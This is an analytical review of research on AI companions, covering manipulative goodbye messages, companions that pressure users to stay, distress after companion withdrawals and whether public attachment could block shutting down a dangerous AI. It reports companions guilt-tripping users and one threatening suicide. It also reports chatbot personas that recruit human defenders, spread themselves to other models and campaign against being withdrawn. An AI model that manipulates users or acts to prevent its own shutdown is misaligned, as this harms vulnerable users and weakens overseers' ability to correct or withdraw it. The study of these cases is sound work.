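| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
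| A plea that Jessie existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people engaged longer than the neutral one. The plea that most resembled a companion begging for its life kept them for the shortest time of the five and made them much more inclined to abandon the app. The hint of a secret kept them longest and put nobody off. The researchers attributed the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that guilt or enjoyment contributed.

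Most people who stayed longer still meant to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many replied out of politeness, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening. But another told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of a secret worked equally well whether they had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. This suggests that curiosity works without a relationship, but we can learn little about a two-year relationship from such short chats. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to guilt might work better on people with a deeper bond.

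### Companions in longer relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults in seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, most of them for more than three months. Thirteen also shared some or all of their chat history, so the researchers did not have to rely entirely on participants' memories.

Some companions pushed for a closer relationship than the user had asked for. One wrote a kind of marriage proposal into a playground scene, and another wrote itself climbing into the user's bed in a story where he had put them in separate rooms. Others expressed needs. A woman who used Maoxiang, the ByteDance app that Doubao sent its users to, said her companion asked every morning whether she truly loved him and would not accept her assurances. When a student told his companion he was tired of studying, it said it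 wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

Another participant's companion would angrily block her after an argument. She quickly used up her free messages winning him back, and then she had to pay for more. A design like this can earn money from a user's fear of losing the relationship, though her account doesn't show that the company intended this.

The worst case involved a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI. Her companion insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Someone outside the company had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from a model playing a disturbed character convincingly rather than from a deliberate attempt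 to retain a customer. The company was still responsible for the missing safeguard, since its service delivered the threat to a real person.

She left anyway. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after an exam also left, although the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. The study's clearest example of somebody who tried to stop and didn't is a third participant, who wanted to quit another companion app, Kindroid, but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive.

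Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews. All four that had lasted three months or less were over, while all four that had lasted more than a year were still going. This pattern could arise even if long relationships are no harder to leave, because relationships that end early are short by definition and people who are happy with a companion tend to keep it.

People often gave ordinary reasons for staying. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults said their companions were always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. Removing the manipulative messages would leave these attractions in place.

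Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users, and recommend that companies make companions accept a break-up gracefully. The recommendation is sensible whether or not companies intended the behaviour. But the study is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, because it had only 16 participants. The researchers found some of them through public posts about their relationships, and most participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

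### From a laboratory to a recall

That 30% of participants spared Nao does not mean 30% of owners would ignore a recall. The participants had known the robot for ten minutes, had no instruction to switch it off, and put nobody at risk by leaving it on. Owners facing a recall may have had their companions for years, which should make them more likely to refuse, but they may also have heard that the companions are dangerous, which should have the opposite effect. The experiments don't show which would matter more. Replika users had real bonds with their companions, but they only imagined the loss when they rated how they would mourn.

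The experiments are more informative about how a companion's own behavior affects people's willingness to switch it off or leave. In the Nao study, nearly everyone who left the robot on had heard it plead, and a provider that controls the software can remove the plea. It can also stop a companion from trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, as Article 19 of China's Interim Measures now appears to require. These changes would be an easy precaution before any withdrawal that depends on users' cooperation, but they wouldn't help with a robot that could no longer receive updates or a companion that a user had moved to a home computer.

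The pleas matter much less when a cloud service is about to close, because someone who lingers for 98 seconds after saying goodbye will still lose access when the servers go off. A companion that begged in the weeks before the closure could still make the user more upset or encourage them to campaign against the decision, but no experiment has tested this.

### A direct test of compliance

A proper test would need to give people time to form a bond and an instruction they could actually disobey. Researchers could give several hundred households the same small robot for six months. In half the homes, chosen at random, the robot would have a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations. In the other half, it would answer the same questions and play the same music but have none of these features. They would measure attachment before anyone heard about a problem, so that the news could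 not affect the answers.

Every household would then get the same notice, saying that the robot had a safety fault and asking them to stop using it and return it for a full refund. The robots would keep working, so their usage records would show who had stopped, whether or not they returned the robot. Some months later, the researchers could ask whether people had rebuilt the character on another service. If 60% of the plain robots' owners stopped, about the same as the share of recalled cars that get repaired, and only 45% of the companions' owners did, the difference would be the effect of companionship on compliance. The researchers would need about 175 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

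Researchers could learn more by varying what the companion said about the recall, with some companions staying silent and others asking their owners to follow the notice. If the owners who were asked complied more, a provider could use the bond to help a withdrawal succeed.

The notice would deceive participants unless the researchers waited for a genuine fault, and an ethics committee would probably want them to exclude anyone who was severely depressed or isolated. That would protect the participants but leave out some of the people most likely to keep an unsafe companion. If a company had a real fault to correct and the danger was small enough to wait, it could include these people by asking all its users to stop voluntarily a week or two before it cut off access. It would then have a record of who stopped while they still had a choice.

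## Thirty companion disruptions compared

No company seems to have run such a test, so the broadest evidence about withdrawals comes from what people wrote online afterwards. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o each covered one or two platforms. Do and colleagues compiled 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, then measured how the language in users' Reddit forums changed after 19 of those events. They call the events disruptions, which include both withdrawals for safety and purely commercial changes, such as a cap on messages.

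### How the researchers found the events

Do and colleagues found 152 apps on Google Play that people could use for companionship and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They searched Google and Google News for each app's name with words such as "update", "ban" and "shut down". A closed app may no longer be in the store, so they also searched for shutdowns using general phrases such as "AI companion" and "AI therapy".

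To qualify, an event had to come from the platform, affect people who already had a relationship with the AI, and appear in an official announcement or the news. The researchers also required evidence that users had reacted badly, unless the users had lost the companion altogether. This requirement kept out routine updates, but it also excluded changes that users accepted quietly. The list therefore can't show how often altering a companion upsets people.

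Sixteen of the platforms were dedicated companions, including three mental-health chatbots and one robot. The other three were ChatGPT, Meta AI and Pi, a general assistant made by Inflection. The list predates China's closures of July 2026.

### Six types of change and three kinds of reason

Two researchers sorted the events by what had changed for the user. The largest group, with 11 events, consisted of endings, in which a company closed a whole service (eight events) or removed one model or character (three). The table also counts the events that had a safety or regulatory reason and those that scored badly on three of the study's risk factors:

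| What changed | Events | Safety or regulatory reason | Relationship cut | No adequate notice | No transition support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service, model or character ended | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| The underlying model changed | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Users could chat less or keep less history | 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Users could talk about fewer things | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
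| One way of reaching the companion closed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 22 | 20 | 22 |

Eleven events had commercial or organisational reasons and five came from ordinary product development. One event had two reasons and is counted in two groups, so the three groups add up to 31 rather than 30.

The "safety or regulatory" category includes Character.AI's and Meta's restrictions on minors and the closure of Yara AI, a mental-health chatbot whose maker had safety concerns. It also includes copyright claims, app-store policies and an upstream supplier's terms, so fewer than 15 of the events began with someone deciding that a companion was dangerous.

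All five restrictions on what users could talk about had safety or regulatory reasons. None came with adequate notice, and Do and colleagues judged that all five had cut the relationship.

### Four risk factors

The researchers chose factors that a company could assess before making a change, and scored each event high or low on all four:

- Relational discontinuity is high if the change removes or substantially restricts something the relationship depended on. It was high in 22 events.
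- Population vulnerability is high if the change directly affects a group that is especially open to harm, such as children or users of a mental-health service. It was high in nine.
- Communication deficit is high if the platform doesn't adequately explain beforehand what will change and when. It was high in 20.
- Transition-support deficit is high if users get no concrete help, such as data export, legacy access, a refund, a farewell or counselling contacts. An apology doesn't count. It was high in 22.

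The two researchers scored the events separately and agreed well, with Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.83. They did not count distressed posts as evidence of vulnerability, because that would have used the outcome to define one of its possible causes. The removal of Replika's erotic role-play therefore scored low on vulnerability, even though some users may have been quite isolated.

The high-or-low ratings are crude. Soulmate's week of notice and Moxie's undated warning both counted as adequate communication. OpenMoxie counted as transition support, even though Embodied announced it only later.

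The scores measure the risk that a change will hurt users, not how dangerous the companion is. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 scored low on relational discontinuity because the same model remained available, even though the update made it less safe.

### Seven million Reddit submissions

The researchers could model 19 events that had a clear starting date and an active forum. For each event, they collected posts and comments from 90 days before it began to 14 days after, for a total of 7.1 million submissions from 44 forums.

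They ran text classifiers over every submission to detect anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal expression, and calculated the share each classifier flagged per day. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used the same kind of classifiers, explains that they look for words and short phrases learned from forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. In earlier tests, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time.

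Grief had two scores, based on a list of phrases typical of bereavement forums. Valence measures how pleasant the phrases' emotional tone is, and activation measures how intense it is.

### The model

The researchers used an interrupted time series, a method for estimating the effect of a change that happens at a known time. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. It projects the earlier trend in hospital admissions for acute coronary events past the date of the ban, and finds that actual admissions were about 11% lower than projected.

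Do and colleagues fitted one equation for each of their seven outcomes. It gives the expected level of, say, anxious expression in event *i* on day *t*, counting from the day of the change:

$$\eta_{it} = \alpha_{p(i)} + \alpha_i + \beta_i t + \mathbf{x}_{it}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i + \theta_i D_{it} + \psi_i D_{it}\,t$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_{p(i)} + \alpha_i$ | The usual level on that platform, adjusted for the particular event |
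| $\beta_i t$ | The trend that was already under way |
| $\mathbf{x}_{it}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i$ | Movement that the forum shared with three control communities |
| $\theta_i D_{it}$ | The jump when the change happens ($D_{it}$ is 0 before that day and 1 from then on) |
| $\psi_i D_{it}\,t$ | The change in the daily trend afterwards |

The control communities were Reddit forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If anxious language also rose in them on the same day, perhaps because of alarming news, the model could attribute part of the companion forum's rise to the same cause.

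The model also pools the events. It estimates a separate jump for each one but treats the 19 jumps as varying around a common average, which pulls an erratic result from a small forum towards that average. The four risk factors can raise or lower the expected jump for a given event. The model doesn't include the reason for the change, so the study can't show whether people react differently when a company acts for safety.

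### The jump in distress

For the five outcomes measured as shares, the model estimates changes in odds. The table gives the rise for an event with an average risk profile, then the further rise where the relationship was cut or users got no support. Brackets show 95% intervals, and a dash means the researchers did not retain an effect.

| Type of expression | Average event | Extra rise if the relationship was cut | Extra rise without support |
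|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% (0.3 to 20.6) | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% (0.2 to 11.9) | 12.3% (−1 to 28) | – |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% (−1.2 to 25.3) | 45.6% (10 to 91) | – |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% (3 to 77) | 49.2% (7 to 108) |
| Depression | – | 9.7% (−1 to 21) | 7.7% (−3 to 19) |

An 11.5% rise in the odds of suicidal expression can be a small change in absolute terms. If 2% of a forum's posts show suicidal expression, the odds are 2 to 98. Raising them by 11.5% gives about 2.23 to 98, or 2.2% of posts. On a forum with a thousand posts a day, that is about two more such posts daily, though each could come from someone in real danger.

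Several of the intervals include zero because Do and colleagues selected effects by their local false sign rate, not by whether the interval excluded zero. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) defines this rate as the probability of being wrong about whether an effect is positive or negative. Do and colleagues kept as many effects as they could while holding the average rate among them to 5%. They kept 22 of 70, so we should expect about one of the 22 to have the wrong sign.

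Because the 5% is an average, some individual results are less certain. The interval for suicidal expression implies a roughly 96% chance that it really rose after an average event. Grief activation also rose, by 0.23 standard deviations, but the chance that this rise is real is only about 90%.

### The following two weeks

Some of the distress faded quickly. Where users had no support, loneliness rose more at first but then fell by an extra 3.8% a day, so the gap would have closed in about ten days. The average rise in stress would have taken about two weeks to disappear.

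The decline may mean that people were recovering, or that the most upset users had stopped posting or moved to another companion's forum. It's hard to tell with only 14 days of data.

Poor communication made no detectable difference on the first day. Depressed language then rose by an extra 1.4% a day after poorly communicated disruptions, though the interval again includes zero. The comparison is difficult because people who get notice may start grieving before the change. Character.AI announced its ban on minors nearly four weeks before it took full effect, so a model that measures from the day it took full effect would include those weeks in the baseline.

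### Nineteen events and four explanations

Seven million submissions make the daily measurements quite precise, but the comparison between events rests on 19 cases. If transition support was as common among them as in the full list, only about five had it, so one or two unusual events could account for much of its apparent benefit. Companies that offer support may also handle changes better in other ways.

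The finding about relational discontinuity is somewhat stronger because it appears across several outcomes. The way the researchers chose events also probably made the difference harder to detect. They could include a shutdown without evidence of complaints but included milder changes only if users had reacted badly, which should have made the two groups look more alike.

However, added distress may not explain the whole gap. If 22 of every 30 modelled events cut the relationship, the estimates imply that the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 23% after those events and fell by about 15% after the others. The fall probably occurred because disappointing updates fill the forum with technical complaints, which makes distressed posts a smaller share of the total. Such updates seem unlikely to make people less suicidal.

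Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn that neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, so each extra day adds less information than it seems to. The equation does not account for this, so the intervals may understate the true uncertainty. The model also cannot separate the effects of changes that happen together. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5, so people may have been upset about losing the old model, getting the new one, or both.

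### What the classifiers detect

Like the programs that sorted the Replika posts, the classifiers measure language and can't diagnose anyone. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (De Choudhury, 2025) describes a test of models trained to recognise mental illness from substitutes for a diagnosis, such as people's own statements online. The models did well on similar data but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed.

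After a companion changes, users may write that the company "killed" it, and a classifier could mistake this for a sign that the writer is suicidal. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites research showing that models trained on mental-health forums often rely on obvious words such as "depressed".

Even a fairly accurate classifier produces many false positives when the thing it looks for is rare. If 20 posts in a thousand were truly suicidal, and the classifier were wrong about 10% of those and 10% of the rest, it would correctly flag 18 posts and wrongly flag 98. A rise in the share of flagged posts might then come mostly from false positives.

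Human checks in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) showed that a language model often labelled jokes, metaphors and campaigning as general mental-health posts, but that for suicidal posts the greater risk was missing indirect remarks. We therefore can't assume that suicidal thinking rose at all, or that any rise was smaller than 11.5%.

When a change cut the relationship, the language of grief became more intense but also more pleasant (higher in valence). Without transition support, it became less pleasant. Each of these two valence results has about an 8% chance of being in the wrong direction, so neither effect may be real. If they are real, one possible explanation is that farewells contain affectionate words such as "love" and "friend", which would score as pleasant however unhappy the writer is. Yuan and colleagues found a similar combination among Replika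 users, whose grief valence rose relative to two of three comparison groups while their lonely and suicidal language also increased.

### Vulnerable users

There was no sign that distress rose more when a change affected a vulnerable group. This is only weak evidence that those groups are safe. Only nine of the 30 events scored high on this factor, and the statistical model may have included fewer. Moxie's young users don't post on Reddit. When Character.AI barred minors, posts from adults who had lost nothing would have diluted any reaction from teenagers on its forum.

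Do and colleagues accordingly still recommend extra care with vulnerable users, citing the distress of children who lost Moxie.

### Distress without a measure of compliance

None of the seven outcomes measures whether anyone stopped using a companion. The study supports the claim that distress follows withdrawals, but it provides no evidence that attached users keep using unsafe companions.

The comparison also can't show whether users would have been better off keeping their companions. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than those who stopped for one and spent more time with people. They were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. But 84% of participants mostly used AI to get things done, and participants knew the break was temporary.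 Someone who loses a Replika partner after two years may react very differently.

Researchers could use the Reddit archive to study migration between companions by checking how many people who posted in one companion's forum before a shutdown later appeared in another's. To protect users' privacy, Do and colleagues analysed daily data for whole communities and did not follow individual accounts.

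## How attachment affected each withdrawal

Companies have clearly reversed two companion withdrawals after users protested: Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika in 2023, and OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o in 2025. Only Luka had acted for safety, and it reversed only part of the change. In the cases below, no users kept a cloud companion running against the will of the company that controlled it. So attachment has probably helped weaken a safety measure at least once, by leading users to pressure the provider. There is much less evidence of users refusing to comply with a withdrawal.

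| Case | Reason | Who held the switch | Notice | What users did | Did the provider give way? | Was the safety aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aibo, 2006–2014 | Commercial | Owners | Repairs continued for eight years after production ended | Found other repairers, held funerals | No | No safety aim |
| Jibo, 2019 | Company had failed | Holder of its assets | Spoken farewell with no date | Wrote farewells | No | No safety aim |
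| Replika, 2023 | Safety, after an Italian order | Luka | None | Complained, asked for refunds, discussed ways round the filter | Yes, for existing users outside Italy | Partly |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Organisational changes | Its operators | About a week | Mourned, tried to rebuild | No | No safety aim |
| Moxie, 2024 | Funding fell through | Embodied | Days, with no firm date | Offered higher fees, asked for the software | Partly, by releasing OpenMoxie | No safety aim |
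| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Product upgrade | OpenAI | None | Protested | Yes, for paying users | No safety aim given |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Safety of minors | Character.AI | Four weeks | Grieved and complained; evasion uncounted | No | Partly |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Low use, according to OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks | Protested more than in August | No | No safety aim given |
| Doubao and Qwen, 2026 | New rules, probably also cost | ByteDance and Alibaba | 6 to 12 days | Complained, exported chats, rebuilt companions | No | Unmeasured |

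Only three of the nine withdrawals had a safety purpose, and in China the purpose was the regulators' rather than the companies'.

### When providers gave way

Restrictions lasted when the law required them or the company was being sued. Character.AI was facing lawsuits from bereaved families when it barred minors, and China's rules applied to every provider. OpenAI was also defending itself in court by the time it retired GPT-4o for good.

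The cases also divide in the same way by how much notice users got and how much money the company stood to lose. Luka and OpenAI had given no warning before the changes they reversed, and both had upset paying customers. Character.AI gave four weeks' notice and earned little from its teenagers, while Doubao's agents were costing ByteDance money. With so few cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. Legal pressure is probably the strongest candidate, because Luka gave way everywhere except in Italy, although Italy was also a small market.

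Advance notice may have reduced the pressure to reverse a withdrawal. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* (2025), Anthropic gave about two months' notice before shutting off three of its Claude 3 models. About 200 people then held a funeral for them, including a "resurrection ritual", in a San Francisco warehouse. They were clearly fond of the models, but a funeral puts less pressure on a company than a campaign does. ChatGPT also had far more users, about 700 million a week, so notice may not explain the difference.

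A company can also yield on access but insist on a narrower safety measure, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o and then began routing some emotional conversations to other models.

### Refusal and evasion

Users can disobey a withdrawal only if the companion still works, which is mainly true of robots that run without a server and services that stay open to some people but not others. Sony never recalled Aibo, so its owners had no recall to disobey. Nobody has counted the teenagers who got round Character.AI's age checks or the Replika users who evaded its filter. Programmers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API after its retirement were not evading the withdrawal, because OpenAI still sold that access.

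This doesn't establish whether attached users comply less than others. Even a count of the teenagers still on Character.AI would need a comparison with a service that users aren't attached to. The switch-off experiments don't answer the question either, because participants had only just met the robots.

### Migration

Moving or rebuilding a companion is the best-documented way of keeping one after a withdrawal. People tried this after Soulmate closed and after OpenAI changed ChatGPT, and more people tried it after Doubao closed its agents.

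The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Lai uses this distinction to explain why so few #keep4o posts describe migration. In Banks's study of Soulmate, users who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved it as permanently dead. Lai thinks most of GPT-4o's users saw their companion as tied to the model, so they could not take it elsewhere and could only complain.

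If so, making companions easy to export should reduce the pressure on a provider to reverse a withdrawal, but it also sends more people to places where the provider cannot protect them. The theory does not fully fit users in China, some of whom exported their companions while also campaigning for the originals.

Migration may also have been more common among GPT-4o's users than it appears from the protest posts. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched Reddit by hand for people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These users fairly often moved the persona to other models, and the chatbot had often suggested the move. Some kept what Lopez calls "spores", collections of text that define a persona so that it can reappear elsewhere, and shared guides that people without technical skills could follow. These users were unusual, and Lopez did not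 count them systematically, but a search for #keep4o on X would have missed many of them.

Migrating an unsafe companion to a home computer can also leave it less supervised. Its provider could have shut it down before the move, but afterward it is more like an Aibo, which only its owner can switch off.

### Other explanations for the reversals

Even where users protested and a company gave way, attachment may not have been the reason. A financial motive could explain most of the outcomes. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, and Luka restored a feature it had sold to subscribers. Wu cites estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's net revenue from mobile apps rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. But the people who paid that day could not yet have grown attached to the model, so the increase doesn't show how much its devoted users were worth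 to OpenAI in 2025.

Revenue and attachment are hard to separate, since people may pay for a companion because they are attached to it. Moxie is the one case that revenue alone does not explain well. Its maker, Embodied, was closing and had few future sales to protect, yet it kept its servers on for several more weeks and released software that let families keep their robots. Sympathy for attached customers may have been reason enough, though the company may also have wanted to protect its reputation or the value of its remaining assets.

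Another possibility is that the replacement really was worse. Some users found GPT-5 less creative and less pleasant to work with, and Lai quotes one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others said that GPT-4o's successors had become cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested that complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. Even if empathy stayed the same, people could have had good reason to miss the older model's style or its usefulness for their work.

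Judging by Wu's figures, many campaigners did not separate the quality of the model from their relationship with it. Of the posts that praised the way GPT-4o talked, only 11% gave no other reason for keeping it, and 42% also mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship. Among posts that valued its personalised help or a history of working together, 63% mentioned at least one of these. It may not be clear whether these people had lost a good product or a friend, since the relationship was part of what they valued in the product.

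Anger at losing a choice probably led some people to protest. In Wu's study, users' rights was the major reason most often given alone, in 34% of the posts that mentioned it. But this anger doesn't explain as well why OpenAI reversed only the first removal of GPT-4o, since people lost the choice both times.

A small group may also have made the attachment look more widespread than it was. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 110,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025, but had received more than 58 million views. Most people who miss a chatbot never post about it, so the attached group was certainly larger. But a company under pressure could easily overestimate how many people share a complaint because it is so visible.

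Altman's response to the August backlash gave some support to more than one of these explanations. He said that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. But the mistake he admitted was suddenly removing models that "users depended on in their workflows". Platformer describes complaints both from people whose work had been disrupted and from people who felt bereft.

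Companies could separate the explanations better than outside researchers can:

- Cancellations in the days before a reversal would show whether people who used the model for companionship were more likely to leave than people who used it for work.
- A blind comparison of the old and new models would test the complaint about quality. If people preferred the old one only when they knew which it was, their objection would be to losing that particular companion.
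- Giving some users, chosen at random, a choice of replacement would show how much of the anger came from having none.
- Internal messages would show which losses the executives were discussing when they changed their minds. The lawsuits over GPT-4o could bring some of these out.

### Attachment and the shutdown of a dangerous AI

Some writers think these disputes are an early sign of a larger problem, where public attachment to AI systems makes it hard to shut down a dangerous one. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that the time to intervene is limited. A company can change a new system fairly easily, but once many people regard it as a partner, even a safety update becomes damaging to politicians or the company.

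Naito collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78% expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito also contrasts the GPT-4o and Replika cases with two changes to systems that inspired little attachment: safety filters on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the latter two cases, people mainly complained about performance, cost or creative limits.

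The contrast is plausible, but Naito chose the four cases as illustrations and does not say how to measure the attachment in each. Posts from two days of protest also can't show whether the writers would have accepted a change they knew was for safety. The period for acting did not close permanently, since OpenAI retired the same model six months later despite a larger protest. Naito expects robots to make the problem worse, which is a reasonable worry if the maker cannot switch them off remotely.

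*Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) suggests that believing an AI is conscious could give people a stronger reason to resist its withdrawal. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, published the essay twelve days after the launch of GPT-5. He argued that within a few years developers could build a system that seems conscious by combining existing abilities such as fluent language, a personality, a long memory, apparent desires and claims to have experiences. He saw no evidence that AI systems were conscious, but because nobody can observe consciousness directly, it would be hard to refute someone who insisted that their AI was suffering. He expected some people to come to believe that AI systems have a right not to be switched off, and to campaign for laws to protect them.

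Suleyman was mainly worried about delusions, dependence and political division. He did not describe the public blocking an emergency shutdown, but his argument can easily be extended to that case. If thousands of people believe that switching off a system would kill someone, they have a moral reason to prevent the shutdown, and officials may hesitate.

The campaign for GPT-4o did not depend much on that belief. Wu found claims about rights and welfare in only 12% of the posts that made demands, and that category includes the rights of humans as well as AI. Suleyman wants developers to avoid making AI that claims to have feelings or to suffer. This might prevent some of the campaigns he fears, but people can grow attached to a warm, attentive chatbot without thinking it is conscious.

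Lopez suggests that the AI might recruit its own defenders. Lopez found that in April 2025 some users began posting manifestos largely written by a chatbot persona. They also spread short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, and some campaigned for AI rights. Lopez calls many of these personas parasitic because they fed their users' false beliefs and used those users to spread. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Lopez warned that future models would know that recruiting defenders had worked, since they could learn it from accounts of the episode in their training data.

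Lopez thought the pattern had most likely emerged without a deliberate plan, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. A simpler explanation for the August campaign is that OpenAI had made a flattering model, people liked it, and they complained when it disappeared. A model that encourages whatever its user already wants would also encourage a user who wanted to save it. Even without a plan, if companies keep the models that people fight for and retire the rest, the surviving models will tend to be those that inspire the most loyalty, whether or not they are safe.

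One reader of Lopez's post objected that the comparison with parasites leaves out what the users believe. The reader called their behaviour misguided altruism, since someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has an obvious reason to help it. The reader compared Lopez's approach to explaining Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Lopez answered that a relationship can be parasitic even if the person enters it willingly, and that many of these users were also moved by a sense of importance that the AI had encouraged.

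This disagreement affects how a company should respond. If people defend an AI because they believe it can suffer, the company could give them evidence and reasons, and would have to take seriously the question of whether it can. If the AI has manipulated them, changing the model may help more. Lopez noticed that after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, many people began returning to their old interests, so some of the resistance to a withdrawal may fade after it happens.

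*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, tries to turn the parasite comparison into predictions. It treats the text pattern that spreads between people and models as the parasite and the persona as only a symptom, so even a persona that seems kind could belong to a harmful pattern. It predicts that features that help the pattern survive, including a wish for continuity and advocacy of AI rights, should become more common, and that distinct varieties should develop to suit different ways of spreading. If the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, that would count against the theory, and researchers could now check. The essay also warns that some remedies could be worse than the problem, such as removing all personality from models or training them to deny more firmly that they have a persona.

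The public is also unlikely to take one side. *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict* predicts long and confused disagreement, among both experts and the public, over whether AI systems are sentient and what they deserve. Some people would then want to protect a system while others would want it withdrawn. This division could still delay a decision, particularly if politicians want to avoid the argument.

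The companion cases offer some reassurance that a company could withdraw a system in an obvious emergency. Protesters could not keep a cloud service running, and even Platformer, which wants companies to give months of notice, makes an exception for a risk of catastrophic harm. Withdrawal is harder when the danger builds slowly and remains in dispute, as the alleged harm from GPT-4o did. A company might then keep an unsafe system running for months because its users love it and the proof is incomplete. Businesses that relied on the system for their work could be an even bigger obstacle, without being emotionally attached to it.

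### When users are right to resist

Some attached users have good reasons to resist a withdrawal. Lai quotes one person who credited GPT-4o with saving them from "anxiety and depression", and Platformer cites a similar Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes. Even Lopez describes effects ranging from preventing suicide to causing it. These accounts can't show how the same people would have fared without the model. But companions have relieved loneliness in some experiments, which makes it more believable that withdrawing one may take away something that helps.

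Users may also reasonably doubt that a companion is unsafe. Italy's regulator never found that erotic role-play harmed adults, and the Chinese companies closed tutors along with virtual lovers. OpenAI did not cite safety when it retired GPT-4o, so users had no safety argument to assess. People can fairly ask to see any evidence of danger a company has, especially when ending the service would also save it money.

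Protest can also improve a bad decision. After the August protest, Altman promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering, and the next time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it gave two weeks' notice. Wu argues more generally that after releasing a change, companies should use people's experiences to find out its effects, which earlier tests could easily miss.

A user's testimony is much better evidence about that user than about other users. Someone who found GPT-4o comforting may know nothing about a stranger whose delusions it reinforced, and people who have died can't give their own accounts. OpenAI could have responded to the August complaints by apologizing, setting a clear end date and offering a short extension to those who needed it.

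## What reduces harm when a companion is withdrawn

A short extension gives people time to prepare, but it also keeps them talking to a system that may be harming them. Much of the advice on withdrawing companions involves this trade-off, and researchers have tested very little of that advice. Advance notice seems to be the only practice studied in an experiment where people actually lost a companion, and that experiment had 26 participants.

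### Advance notice

A good notice explains what will change, when and why. It should also reach users through channels outside the app. Providers have given anywhere from no warning to about two months' notice.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, tested whether a warning makes losing an AI companion easier. Participants talked to a companion in an immersive setting, and the interaction then ended suddenly for one group and after a warning for the other. People who had the warning felt less loss, and the largest difference was in sadness. If warnings made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time (p = 0.011). The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that the other measures did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.252).

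The warning seemed to help attached people most. Among participants with a strong one-sided bond, it reduced the sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 among the rest. But if the groups were of similar size, each of these comparisons involved only about 13 people, too few to establish that attached people benefit more. The researchers also found no commercial disadvantage to giving a warning, but a study this small could easily miss one.

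The experiment supports telling people before a companion disappears, but it can't show how much notice they need after a two-year relationship. Weeks of notice also give people time to campaign against the withdrawal or copy the companion elsewhere, which participants in the experiment couldn't do.

Evidence from real withdrawals is less encouraging. Do and colleagues found no immediate difference in distress between disruptions with and without adequate notice. *Abrupt Termination*, an essay by a clinician, reports that many users experienced the end of GPT-4o as abrupt even though OpenAI had announced it. One woman, who could not eat or sleep, said, "I am grieving because someone I love is being taken away." Her words suggest that she began grieving before the loss. If so, notice may spread the distress over a longer period as well as reduce it.

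### How people interpret an ending

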